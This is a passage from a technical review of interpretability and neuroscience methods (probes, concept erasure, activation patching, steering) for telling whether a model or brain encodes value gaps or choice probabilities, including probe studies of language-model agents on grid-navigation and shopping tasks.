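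The nearest match is a human brain-imaging study, *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (2020), in which Tomov, Truong and colleagues scanned 31 people as they chose between two options. A "safe" option always gave the same reward within a block of trials, while a "risky" option's reward varied around a fixed average. The researchers drew each option's average independently of whether it was safe or risky, so uncertainty could vary separately from the value gap. People's choices appeared to depend less on the gap when both options were risky than when both were safe, although the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.07).

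Tomov and colleagues then searched for brain activity that tracked the absolute gap or the absolute gap divided by total uncertainty, which is the number inside Φ and so corresponds to the probability of being better. They found no significant cluster for either. The brain could still carry both signals, because the two predictors overlap and the regression assigns the variation they share to neither. Activity in the motor cortex did track the weighted combination of the gap and uncertainty that best predicted people's choices, but the gap is part of that combination.

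## Why do distributed representations make the test hard?

Even if a design varies the value gap and the choice probability separately, researchers have to find each quantity in the activations. This is hard because a single unit usually responds to several quantities, which neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*, and each quantity is spread over many units.

Suppose one unit's activation is gap + habit and another's is gap − habit. Neither unit encodes the gap alone, but half their sum is the gap and half their difference is the habit. Someone who labelled the units one at a time would miss this.

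The weights of a successful probe don't identify the code either. Suppose a third unit duplicates the first. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the three units then give exactly the gap, and so do weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The fitting procedure determines which set of weights a researcher gets.

Mixing is common in both artificial networks and brains. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* trained a network to judge either colour or motion depending on a cue, and about 21.6% of its units responded to both the cue and the stimuli. Mixing doesn't require training. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated networks with random, fixed internal connections, and in 99.9% of units the response to a choice depended on the phase of the task.

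Some neuroscientists do find specialised neurons. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes three groups in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in valuing options: neurons for the value of each offer, for the value of the chosen offer, and for the choice itself. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned one variable to each mouse neuron, then repeated the analysis without that restriction. They conclude that signals differ between cortical layers in the same way with or without it. That makes their result more secure, but it doesn't show whether each neuron encodes only one variable.

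### A gap that no single unit carries

Suppose two units have activations tanh(gap) and tanh(2 × gap), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If p is the choice probability of a softmax agent, the first activation equals 2p − 1 when b = 2, and the second equals 2p − 1 when b = 4. Anyone who examined either unit alone would therefore conclude that it carries a choice probability.

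A linear probe can combine the two units as (8 × first − second)/6. For small x, tanh(x) is close to x − x³/3, so eight times the first unit is about 8 × gap − (8/3) × gap³, and the second is about 2 × gap − (8/3) × gap³. Subtracting cancels the cubed terms and leaves about 6 × gap, which dividing by 6 reduces to about the gap itself. At a gap of 0.5, the result is 0.489. A linear probe can therefore read the gap even when no single unit is linear in it.

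The fourth column below shows how far this works. The last column shows the probe with the lowest squared error when gaps are spread evenly from −3 to 3.

| Gap | First unit | Second unit | (8 × first − second)/6 | Best-fitting probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.380 | 0.200 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.489 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.964 | 0.855 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.999 | 1.119 | 2.15 |
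| 3 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.160 | 2.31 |

The best-fitting probe uses weights of about 5.1 and −2.8 and has an R-squared of 0.97. The first unit alone would give an R-squared of 0.93, and the second 0.86. The probe that uses both units exceeds the R-squared ceiling for a single choice probability.

The same probe gives the wrong sign for every gap smaller than about 0.3, so it ranks the two options incorrectly in a tenth of cases. It still scores 0.97 because errors on small gaps add little to the squared error.

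### Noise and precision

At a gap of 3, both units are almost flat. Going from 3 to 4 changes the first unit by 0.0043 and the second by 0.00001. With exact activations, a nonlinear probe could still recover any gap. But a probe that used only the first unit to tell 3 from 4 would need a weight of about 230, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in that unit would become noise of about 2.3 in the probe's output, more than twice the difference of 1 between the gaps. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, both units round to exactly 1 for all gaps above about 3.5, so no probe can distinguish those gaps using these units.

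Later layers are subject to the same limits and also have their own fixed weights. If the task requires only picking the better option, training does not particularly favor the weights that make the cubed terms cancel. The probe may therefore compute a gap that the model never computes.

Adding noise to the activations when fitting and testing the probe shows how much a result depends on such fine differences. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each unit, the best probe on both units scores 0.921 and the best probe on the first unit alone scores 0.917, so the second unit's contribution almost disappears. A probe on a single unit whose activation was one third of the gap, and so also ranged from −1 to 1, would still score 0.97 with the same noise.

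Saturating units can also carry a gap robustly. For example, three units with activations tanh(gap − 2), tanh(gap) and tanh(gap + 2) each level off at a different gap, and their sum is 0.54, 1.00, 1.96 and 2.76 at gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. Noise of 0.1 in each unit moves the sum by only about 0.17. The three units can reasonably be said to carry the gap jointly, although each looks like a choice probability with a bias towards one option. The noise test would distinguish this case from the two-unit example, but looking at the shape of individual responses would not.

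The noise should have a realistic size, which researchers could estimate by measuring how much the activations vary when irrelevant details of the input change, such as the order in which a prompt lists past results. They should report the average error separately for small, medium and large gaps, along with how often the probe gets the sign right. A single R-squared does not show the wrong signs at small gaps or the flattening at large ones.

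### Angles between probe directions

Another way to look for separate codes is to fit one probe to the gap and another to the choice probability, then compare their weights. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A cosine near 1 does not by itself show that the model stores only one quantity.

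Suppose instead that one unit holds the gap and another holds the choice probability, both scaled to a variance of 1. With b = 10 and gaps spread evenly from −1 to 1, the two quantities have a correlation of 0.94. Without noise, each probe puts all its weight on its own unit, and the cosine between the probes is 0. If each unit has independent noise with a variance of 0.1, the best gap probe also uses the choice-probability unit, because it provides a second measurement of nearly the same quantity. The cosine rises to 0.71. If the noise is as large as the signal, the cosine rises to 0.98, an angle of about 10 degrees, even though the model still stores the two quantities in separate units.

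Probes that classify statements as true or false have a similar problem. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains that logistic regression can tilt a probe away from a feature's own direction to reduce interference from another feature that isn't at right angles to it. Its simple alternative is to use the direction from one class's average activations to the other's. But *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) notes that correlated features can stop classification-style probes from finding the right direction, and using averages doesn't solve that problem here. If b is constant, splitting cases at a gap of 0.3 produces the same two groups as splitting them at the matching choice probability, so the direction for the gap and the direction for the probability are identical whatever the model stores.

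Correlations between features can also affect which directions a network uses to represent them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained very small networks to fit four features into two dimensions. The networks tended to put features that always occurred together at right angles, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. A right angle between two directions may therefore reflect how often the features coincide in the training data, and is weak evidence of whether the network computes them separately.

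A large angle between two probes is weak evidence too. In the data that *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) analyses, activations vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Two probes can have very different weights in the thousands of remaining dimensions and still give nearly the same output. The paper therefore weights the cosine by the covariance of the data, which makes it equal to the correlation between the two probes' outputs.

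Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, used this weighted cosine to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would classify another, as measured by AUC. Across 24 datasets and three language models, the weighted cosine between that probe and one trained on the second dataset predicted the AUC with an R-squared above 0.93 in every condition, while the R-squared for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06. All of the tasks had two classes, so the result concerns ranking and not the size of a gap.

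The weighted cosine is better than the ordinary cosine for predicting whether a probe will transfer, but it doesn't show how many quantities a model stores. In the example with separate units and no noise, the ordinary cosine is 0 and the weighted one is 0.94, because the gap and the choice probability correlate in the data. The weighted cosine is more informative when the two are less correlated. In the earlier design with four combinations of payouts and pulls, the outputs of perfect probes for the gap and for the probability of being better would correlate at only about 0.61.

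Even a true similarity between two features' directions doesn't show that one feature influences the other. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features. Two features with a high cosine similarity push the activations in similar directions, but they may be active on different words.

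### Value and choice in the orbitofrontal cortex

Neuroscientists have developed methods for separating quantities across a population of mixed neurons. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) offered two monkeys 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 drops of juice. To accept an offer, one monkey had to keep looking at a point on the screen for 4 seconds, and the other for 6.5 seconds. Looking away rejected the offer. The researchers recorded 68 units in one monkey and 342 in the other. A unit is either one neuron or a few neurons whose signals could not be separated.

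Researchers regressed each unit's firing rate on three variables: the size of the offer, whether the monkey accepted it, and the product of the two, which is the reward the monkey could expect given its choice. The coefficients for one variable across all units form a direction, as a probe's weights do. Units often responded to more than one variable, and the coefficients showed no sign of separate groups of specialized units.

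Kimmel and colleagues used a statistical test worth copying. Two sets of coefficients that measure exactly the same thing still correlate imperfectly, because each contains noise. Kimmel and colleagues therefore resampled their trials to estimate what correlation a single shared code would produce with that much noise. They compared the observed correlations with this estimate, rather than with 0 as researchers usually do. The observed correlations were significantly closer to 0 than the estimate, so the directions carried at least some independent information.

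They then made the three directions perpendicular and tracked the activity along each one. Activity along the offer-size direction distinguished the offers soon after they appeared, stopped doing so by 1.5 seconds, and didn't distinguish acceptance from rejection. Activity along the choice direction didn't distinguish offer sizes, but for most offers it distinguished acceptance from rejection starting at about 2 seconds. By then the monkeys had already made most of their rejections, so this signal probably reflected the decision rather than predicting it. Activity along the third direction varied with offer size only when the monkey had accepted.

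A direction can also stop tracking a quantity that the brain still encodes. After the offer disappeared, the population encoded its size for about 3 more seconds, but more weakly and along a quite different direction, so a probe fitted to the first half second would have missed it.

These results separate the value of an offer from the choice made on a trial, but not the value gap from the choice probability. The work was always the same, so the advantage of accepting depended only on the number of drops. The probability of accepting did too, and Kimmel and colleagues model it as a logistic function of offer size with a cap for lapses. If a monkey's log-odds of accepting were the number of drops minus 2, for example, the five acceptance probabilities would be 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.998, with a correlation of 0.93 to the number of drops. The "value" direction could therefore encode either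 quantity. Including the actual choice in the regression doesn't remove the problem, for the same reason as in the striatum simulations.

The two largest offers provide a possible test. In the illustration, going from 4 to 8 drops adds more to the value gap than going from 0 to 2, but much less to the probability of accepting. If activity along the offer-size direction rose more from 4 to 8 drops than from 0 to 2, that would be evidence against a choice-probability code. A smaller rise could fit either code, because a monkey may not value 8 drops twice as much as 4.

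*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found a similar separation in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same or different. The neurons encoded the numbers precisely, and later encoded the decision in a form that didn't depend on which numbers the monkey had seen. This separates graded inputs from a binary answer, but a decision signal with only two values can't show whether the brain also encodes a graded difference.

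### The values of two offers

With two offers, the brain has to track which value belongs to which offer. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) analysed 929 neurons from five reward-related brain areas in six monkeys. The monkeys saw two gambles, one after the other, on opposite sides of a screen, and then chose one. The gambles differed in the probability and amount of juice.

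For each neuron, the researchers estimated how firing changed with the value of the left offer and with the value of the right offer. Across neurons, these estimates give one direction for left values and one for right values. If the two directions were identical, the activity would show the total value of the offers but not which side had the better one. If they were at right angles, a readout trained to decode the value of left offers would be useless for right offers.

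The trade-off can be worked out for two directions of length 1 with cosine c. If the activity is the left value times the first direction plus the right value times the second, then reading along the first direction gives left + c × right, and reading along the second gives c × left + right. The difference between the readings is (1 − c) × gap. Dividing by 1 − c recovers the gap, but it also magnifies any noise:

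| Cosine c | Output of a left-offer probe for a right offer worth 1 | Noise in the recovered gap, relative to noise along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | gap not recoverable |

At c = 0.5, a probe fitted on the left would rank offers on the right correctly but output half their value. This is another reason to check the slope when transferring a probe between conditions.

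Johnston and colleagues used the same kind of test as Kimmel and colleagues. In all five areas, the value directions for left and right offers were significantly less similar than a single shared direction would be. While an offer was on the screen, they were also more similar than directions at right angles in every area except the posterior cingulate cortex. The paper calls this intermediate arrangement, found in most areas, "semi-orthogonal". A decoder trained to tell high from low values on the left performed above chance on the right. Once the second offer appeared, the directions for the current and remembered offers were nearly at right angles, which could make it easier to compute the difference between the offers' values.

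These findings are good evidence that the brain keeps values tied to positions, but they don't show that it represents the size of the gap separately from the choice probability. The model that supplied the monkeys' subjective values assumes that choices follow a softmax of the difference in value, so in each session the choice probability is a fixed function of the gap. The regression also leaves out the choice probability.

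Intermediate angles could arise even if no activity encodes the two values separately. Suppose some of the activity follows the probability of choosing the offer now on the screen, and some follows the probability of choosing left. The first component rises with the offer's value on either side, while the second rises with value on the left and falls with value on the right. If the two patterns are at right angles across neurons and the first has three times the variance of the second, the cosine between the left and right value directions is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5.

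One of their behavioural results could help to separate the size of a value gap from the probability of a choice. The monkeys made more mistakes when both offers were good or both were poor than when there was one of each, even when the difference in expected value was the same. They weighted probabilities and amounts nonlinearly, so equal differences in expected value may have been unequal differences in subjective value, which could explain the effect. If the effect remained after matching trials on the difference in subjective value, researchers could test whether a readout of the gap stayed the same across trials with equal gaps but different error rates.

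## Can interventions show which quantity a model uses?

A successful probe shows that researchers can decode a quantity from a model's activations, but later layers may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found in *Amnesic Probing* that how accurately a probe decoded a property from the language model BERT didn't correlate with how important that property was for the model's task. To learn what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and observe the output. They can push the activations along a direction (steering), remove a direction (erasure), or replace part of the activations with values from another run (activation patching).

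### Steering along a probe direction

To steer a model, researchers fit a probe and take its weights as a direction. They then run the model on a new case, adding a multiple of the direction to the activations at one layer. If the model now picks option 1 more often, the direction can influence the choice.

Steering along a direction doesn't show whether it represents the value gap or the log-odds. Take a softmax agent with b = 5, gaps spread evenly from −1 to 1, and a case with a gap of 0.1, so that the log-odds are 0.5 and the choice probability is 0.62. Suppose the layer holds the gap and later layers multiply it by 5. Adding one standard deviation of the gap, 0.58, raises the log-odds by 2.9, to 3.4, and the choice probability to 0.97. If the layer holds the log-odds instead, one standard deviation is 2.9, and adding it has the same effect. Every other steering strength also gives matching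 results, because the two directions differ only in units and researchers choose the strength.

The S-shape of the resulting curve doesn't show which quantity the model uses either. In a network with a softmax output, anything that changes the choice probability does so by changing the log-odds, which the softmax converts to a probability along an S-shaped curve. Steering along a direction for a left-option bias would produce the same shape. This limit applies to existing steering experiments on both language-model agents and language models' preferences between tasks.

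Steering is more informative if the amount of evidence varies. Suppose a model chooses each slot machine with the probability that it is the better one, as a Thompson sampler does. Adding 0.1 to the value gap should then move the number inside Φ by about 0.5 when each machine has 10 pulls, and by about 2 when each has 190. Pushing along a direction that holds the final comparison should move that number by the same amount in both cases. But pushing along a direction that merely favours the name of one machine would do the same, so equal shifts can't show that the direction holds log-odds.

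### Erasing a direction

In amnesic probing, researchers remove a property from the activations and measure how much worse the model performs. One common method, iterative null-space projection, removes a probe's direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact method for making a property unreadable to linear probes. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the property if and only if every activation has zero covariance with it, and derives the smallest change to the activations that achieves this. The method therefore also removes other quantities that correlate with the property.

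A layer with two units shows the consequence. One unit holds the gap and the other the choice probability, with b = 10 and gaps spread evenly from −1 to 1. The best straight-line prediction of the choice probability is 0.5 + 0.725 × gap. To erase the gap, LEACE sets the gap unit to its average and subtracts 0.725 × gap from the probability unit. At a gap of 0.3, the probability unit falls from 0.95 to 0.74, which still favours the better option. At a gap of 0.9 it falls from 0.9999 to 0.35, which favours the worse one. The table gives the share of cases in which the network still favours the better option, compared with 100% before erasure:

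| Later layers use | After erasing the gap | After erasing the choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| The gap unit | 50% (chance) | 40% |
| The choice-probability unit | 69% | 50% (chance) |

Performance collapses in all four cases, so a collapse after erasing the gap doesn't show that the network used the gap. If the layer holds log-odds and b is constant, erasing the gap erases the log-odds too.

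Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe a related problem with null-space projection. They prove that a probe can put weight on features of a correlated task even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages those task features. In their experiments, the damage grew with the correlation, until the task classifier was guessing at random. When the classifier didn't use the property to begin with, the projection either lowered its accuracy or made it start using the property.

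Better methods reduce the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared null-space projection with removing random directions. Removing random directions should do less harm than removing a property the model needs, but it did more harm in two of three cases. This never happened with LEACE or with mean projection, a simpler method that gave very similar results. LEACE is therefore a better erasure tool than null-space projection, but the two-unit example already uses it.

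*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a method that erases one property while also keeping the activations' covariance with another. The method tends to preserve accuracy better when the two properties correlate strongly. In the two-unit example, however, it would only magnify what remains in the probability unit about eightfold, and the unit would still favour the wrong option for every gap above 0.69.

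*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable for yes-or-no labels. If an attribute and a task label are associated, erasing the attribute across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly readable among cases with the same task label. The paper's alternative erases only the attribute differences among cases with the same task label. Here, that would mean grouping cases by choice probability and erasing what varies with the gap within each group, which would leave a unit that encodes only choice probability untouched. This requires a design in which the gap varies within groups. With the slot machines, it would also remove information about the number of pulls, because cases with equal choice probabilities but different gaps also differ in number of pulls.

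### Replacing part of one run's activations

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with ones the model itself produced on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the first prompt and store one component's activations. They then run the model on the second prompt, but replace that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for recalling the location.

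Researchers can also replace only the part that lies along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the formula is:

new activations = target activations + (source reading − target reading) × v

A reading is the component of the activations along v. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was in the target run.

### A swap between cases with equal choice probability

Patching can separate the value gap from the choice probability if the source and target cases have the same choice probability but different gaps. Two of the earlier slot-machine cases meet this condition. One has payouts of 7/10 and 3/10 (a gap of 0.4), and the other has payouts of 114/190 and 95/190 (a gap of 0.1).

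The output must also depend on the size of the gap, and a fee on the first machine achieves this. Suppose that the model subtracts the fee from its estimate of the gap and then chooses each machine with the probability that it is better. Researchers show it the target case (114/190 and 95/190), replace part of its activations with values from the source case (7/10 and 3/10), and only then announce the fee. The predictions depend on what the replaced part holds:

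| The replaced part holds | Probability of choosing machine 1, no fee | Fee that makes the model indifferent | Probability with a fee of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no swap) | 0.975 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Choice probability or log-odds | 0.975 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Value gap | nearly 1 | 0.4 | nearly 1 |
| Number of pulls | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Value gap and number of pulls | 0.975 | 0.4 | 0.84 |

Swapping the choice probability has no effect, because it is the same in the source and the target. Swapping the gap raises the break-even fee from 0.1 to 0.4. The choice probability without a fee is a much poorer guide to what the replaced part holds, because it also changes if the part holds only the number of pulls, and stays the same if the part holds both the gap and the number of pulls.

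Researchers should first measure the break-even fee in both cases without any swap. If the fees are the same, the model isn't using the gap to respond to fees, and there is no effect to locate. If they differ, replacing all the activations that hold information about the machines should move the fee to 0.4. A swap at only one position may fail because later layers can get the gap from elsewhere, such as the payouts in a language model's prompt. After the full replacement, researchers can narrow the swap to the direction of a gap probe.

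A swap may also fail because later layers use only part of the information in the direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a "behaviorally binary" subspace as a set of directions that affects the output only through the signs of its values. A probe could read graded gaps from such a subspace, but replacing 0.1 with 0.4 would not change the output because both are positive.

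Another suitable output is a choice that depends on several attributes. Suppose option 1 leads on one attribute by 0.4 in one case and 0.1 in another, with a 0.975 probability of being better on that attribute in both cases. Option 2 leads on a second attribute by 0.25, with a 0.9 probability of being better on it. A model that adds gaps should prefer option 1 in the first case (0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15) and option 2 in the second (0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15). A model that adds log-odds should prefer option 1 in both, because 3.7 − 2.2 = 1.5. Swapping the larger gap into the second case should therefore reverse the choice only if the model adds gaps.

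Researchers could also ask the model how strongly it prefers an option. This is easier, but a rating of 9 out of 10 could mean either that the option is much better or that the model is almost sure the option is slightly better. A fee has the advantage of being in units of reward.

### Swaps that work through an unusual route

A swap can have the predicted effect without changing anything the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always 0, so the network normally uses only the third.

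We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The source reading is higher because the first unit is higher, and the formula spreads that difference over both units. The hidden units therefore change from 1, 0 and 1 to 3, 2 and 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the stored input, but the patch produced it by activating the second unit, which is zero on every normal run.

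Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 when it has to identify which of two people in a sentence received something. They searched one layer for a direction that would make the model name the wrong person. Patching along this direction reduced the log-odds of the right name by 47% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing all of the layer's activations slightly increased the log-odds.

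Wu, Geiger and colleagues (*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, 2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about distributed representations. They apply the same test to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the correct answer also fails the test. They consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch changed the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time.

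Their calculation is correct, so this test alone can't identify a misleading direction. The comparison with the whole layer is more convincing, since a direction that carries the model's normal signal would not usually have a large effect when the whole layer has almost none. The low rate of changed names is less reassuring for a fee experiment, which measures degrees of preference, because a patch that halves the log-odds would distort the result even if the choice stayed the same.

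Steering has the same weakness. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, then add the difference between the two classes' average activations to the activations of two B inputs. Both switch to A, but one does so only because the change activates a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. The researchers also found that three common interventions on real models all moved activations away from their normal distribution, although this isn't always harmful.

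In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted silent pathways in four language models to test how often interventions exploit such routes. On a task that required "he" or "she", they trained a search for directions that produced the intended answer. When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, they accounted for 81–100% of the search's successes. Measuring how far the patched activations were from normal ones didn't help identify these cases. Restricting later units to their normal range and checking whether the effect disappeared worked much better, but was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

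These pathways were artificial, so the high percentages don't measure how common the problem is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In one test of subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30%, but that search had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

In a fee experiment, fixing the direction in advance with a gap probe is therefore safer than searching for whatever direction changes the fee. The method for finding the direction should also be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, sufficiently flexible nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. With such a map, researchers could find a "value gap" to swap even in a model that has none.

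### A value signal used for learning

A model may also use a value for something other than the current choice. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, separated the use of values for choice from their use for learning. In their task, rats first chose between two ports. One choice opened the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, and the other choice did the reverse. The rat then had to enter whichever outcome port had opened. One outcome port gave water with 80% probability and the other with 20%, and these probabilities swapped at unpredictable times.

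The rats learned values for the outcome ports and used them to work out values for the choice ports. The difference between the choice-port values is the value gap that matters for the decision. Across 477 recordings of single neurons or small groups of neurons in six rats, 36% followed the value of the outcome port, while at most 7% followed the value gap. About 1% would be expected by chance, so the signal for the gap was weak but probably real. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the gap with the full decision variable, which includes habits and corresponds to log-odds, so the recordings don't show which of the two the weak signal represents.

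Miller and colleagues then used light to silence the orbitofrontal cortex in nine other rats. Silencing it while a rat received its outcome made the next choice depend less on planning from past rewards. Silencing it between the outcome and the next choice had no detectable effect, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Four control rats that received the light but lacked the protein that makes neurons respond to it showed no effect.

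The details of the change suggest that the silenced signal was used for learning rather than choice. After each outcome, a learner combines the new reward with the old value, which summarises earlier rewards. In simulations, weakening the influence of values on choice reduced the effect of all past outcomes. Weakening the old value's role in learning reduced the effect of earlier outcomes but not of the newest one. The rats showed the second pattern. The outcome during silencing influenced their next choice normally, but the two outcomes before it had less influence.

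This is good evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies values for learning in this task. The evidence that it plays no part in choosing is weaker, because a small effect could go undetected in nine rats, and disturbing the area changed choices in other studies that used different tasks. The value signals were strong and the rats used them, even though silencing the area just before a choice did not detectably change that choice. An erasure experiment that measured only the current choice would have missed the signals' role in updating the values that guide later choices.

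## What do probes find in agents that plan over several steps?

Miller and colleagues found strong value signals in rats, but the signals made no detectable difference to the rats' next choice. Some language-model agents show a similar separation between value signals and choices. Luo and colleagues found that linear probes often ranked the available actions correctly in situations where the agent took a worse one. A signal that keeps the right order while the agent chooses wrongly can't simply be the agent's choice.

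### The grid and the online shop

Luo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Instruct at two sizes, 7B and 32B, and GPT-OSS-20B. In their Grid task, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map with obstacles. It sees only the four cells next to it, but the prompt also lists every cell it has seen so far. Qwen 7B reached the goal on 12.6% of the maps, Qwen 32B on 58.1% and GPT-OSS on 54.6%.

In many runs, the agent got into a loop, repeating the same pair of moves. The example prompts include the agent's map but no record of its past moves. Once revisiting the cells in a loop adds nothing to the map, the prompts repeat exactly, so an agent that always takes its most probable move repeats its moves too.

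The value of a move in Grid is minus the number of steps remaining after it, counting unseen cells as free. In one example, the goal is three cells above the agent, with an obstacle directly above the agent. Moving left or right leaves 4 steps and moving down leaves 6, so the values are −4, −4 and −6.

In WebShop, the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches a request. The estimated value of a product is the average reward over the 40 sampled continuations, so a suitable product can have a low value if the agent tends not to buy it after clicking it. Luo and colleagues compared the agent's preferred product with up to two others it also picked in 48 samples. This excludes situations where the choice was almost certain.

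The WebShop probe reads each product's activations at its identifier in the list of allowed clicks, before the model has written anything. An identifier such as "b09lskqf8c" contains no information about the product, so the model must have already brought any information about quality at that position from the description earlier in the prompt.

### When the probe is right and the agent is wrong

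The table shows how often the probe and the agent's most probable action were right in the same situations.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the agent right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
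| WebShop, GPT-OSS | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

A probe that ranked moves by their choice probability would always put the agent's own move first. In Grid, such a probe would be right in 41% of situations for Qwen 7B and in 62% and 64% for the other two. The actual probes were right in at least 97.9% of situations.

The WebShop result shows this even more clearly, although the probe is less accurate. The agents preferred the better product in only 49%, 55% and 50% of cases, so the log-odds between two products contained almost no information about which was better. The probe was still right in more than 80% of cases, so it isn't reading the log-odds of the current choice.

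Noise in the estimated values can't explain most of these mismatches. Suppose 40 continuations were too few to rank some of the pairs, so the labels for those pairs were random. A probe would get only about half of those pairs right, so an accuracy of 80% on new pairs means that at most 40% of the labels were random. Noise would then make the agent appear wrong on at most 20% of all pairs, but it appeared wrong on about 50%.

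The Grid percentages should be read with more caution. If the test situations include the repeated steps of a loop, a single wrong preference counts many times. Some moves may also be wrong only by the researchers' definition of value. The prompt tells the agent that an unknown cell is not necessarily free, so a cautious agent might reasonably avoid a short route through unseen cells.

Okcu and colleagues avoid that second problem by inferring the values from the agent's own moves. But the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves from activations before the model reasoned, and 45.2% from activations afterwards. If the agent can move in four directions, random guessing would predict 25%. They also describe three cases where the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. At least some mistakes are therefore hard to explain as sensible choices under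 different values.

### Does the probe compute the values itself?

A probe might rank moves correctly even if the model had stored only the map and the probe computed the best move itself. On a map without obstacles, this takes little planning. The probe could score each move by how far away the goal is in that direction, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates in the prompt. The move with the highest score always shortens the path.

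Obstacles make this harder. In the example above, the obstacle means that the distance left after moving down is 6 instead of 4. If the goal were directly below the agent, the same obstacle would not change that distance. A linear probe that had only the coordinates and a label for each cell would have to give the obstacle the same effect in both cases. To get both right, the probe needs activations that already combine information about the obstacle and the goal.

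Luo and colleagues found the map in the activations. A linear probe labelled all 25 cells correctly as free, blocked or unseen in 72–80% of cases, while guessing each cell's most common label never got a whole map right. The probe for each cell's distance to the goal remained accurate where an obstacle forced a detour, and its accuracy improved substantially in the middle and later layers.

These results make it unlikely that the action-value probe simply reads a stored map, but they don't show that the model computes path lengths as part of its planning. A large network mixes its inputs in many ways, and a probe with thousands of weights can exploit mixtures that the model itself doesn't use. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network would show how well it can do from mixing alone. Comparing layers would also help. If the map became readable in one layer and the path lengths only several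 layers later, the model would probably have computed the path lengths in between.

None of this tests the size of a gap. Without a discount, the values of two legal moves in Grid differ by 0 or 2 steps, but adding a discount would vary the gaps without any new recordings. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and each remaining step multiplies the value by 0.9. If the agent is 2 steps from the goal, a good move leaves 1 step and a bad one leaves 3, so the gap is 0.9 − 0.729, or about 0.17. At 8 steps from the goal, the gap is only about 0.09. To predict these gaps, a linear probe would need activations that combine which move is better with the distance to the goal. The gaps vary in WebShop, but Luo and colleagues fitted and scored the probe only on which product was better.

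### Steering with the probe and with natural changes

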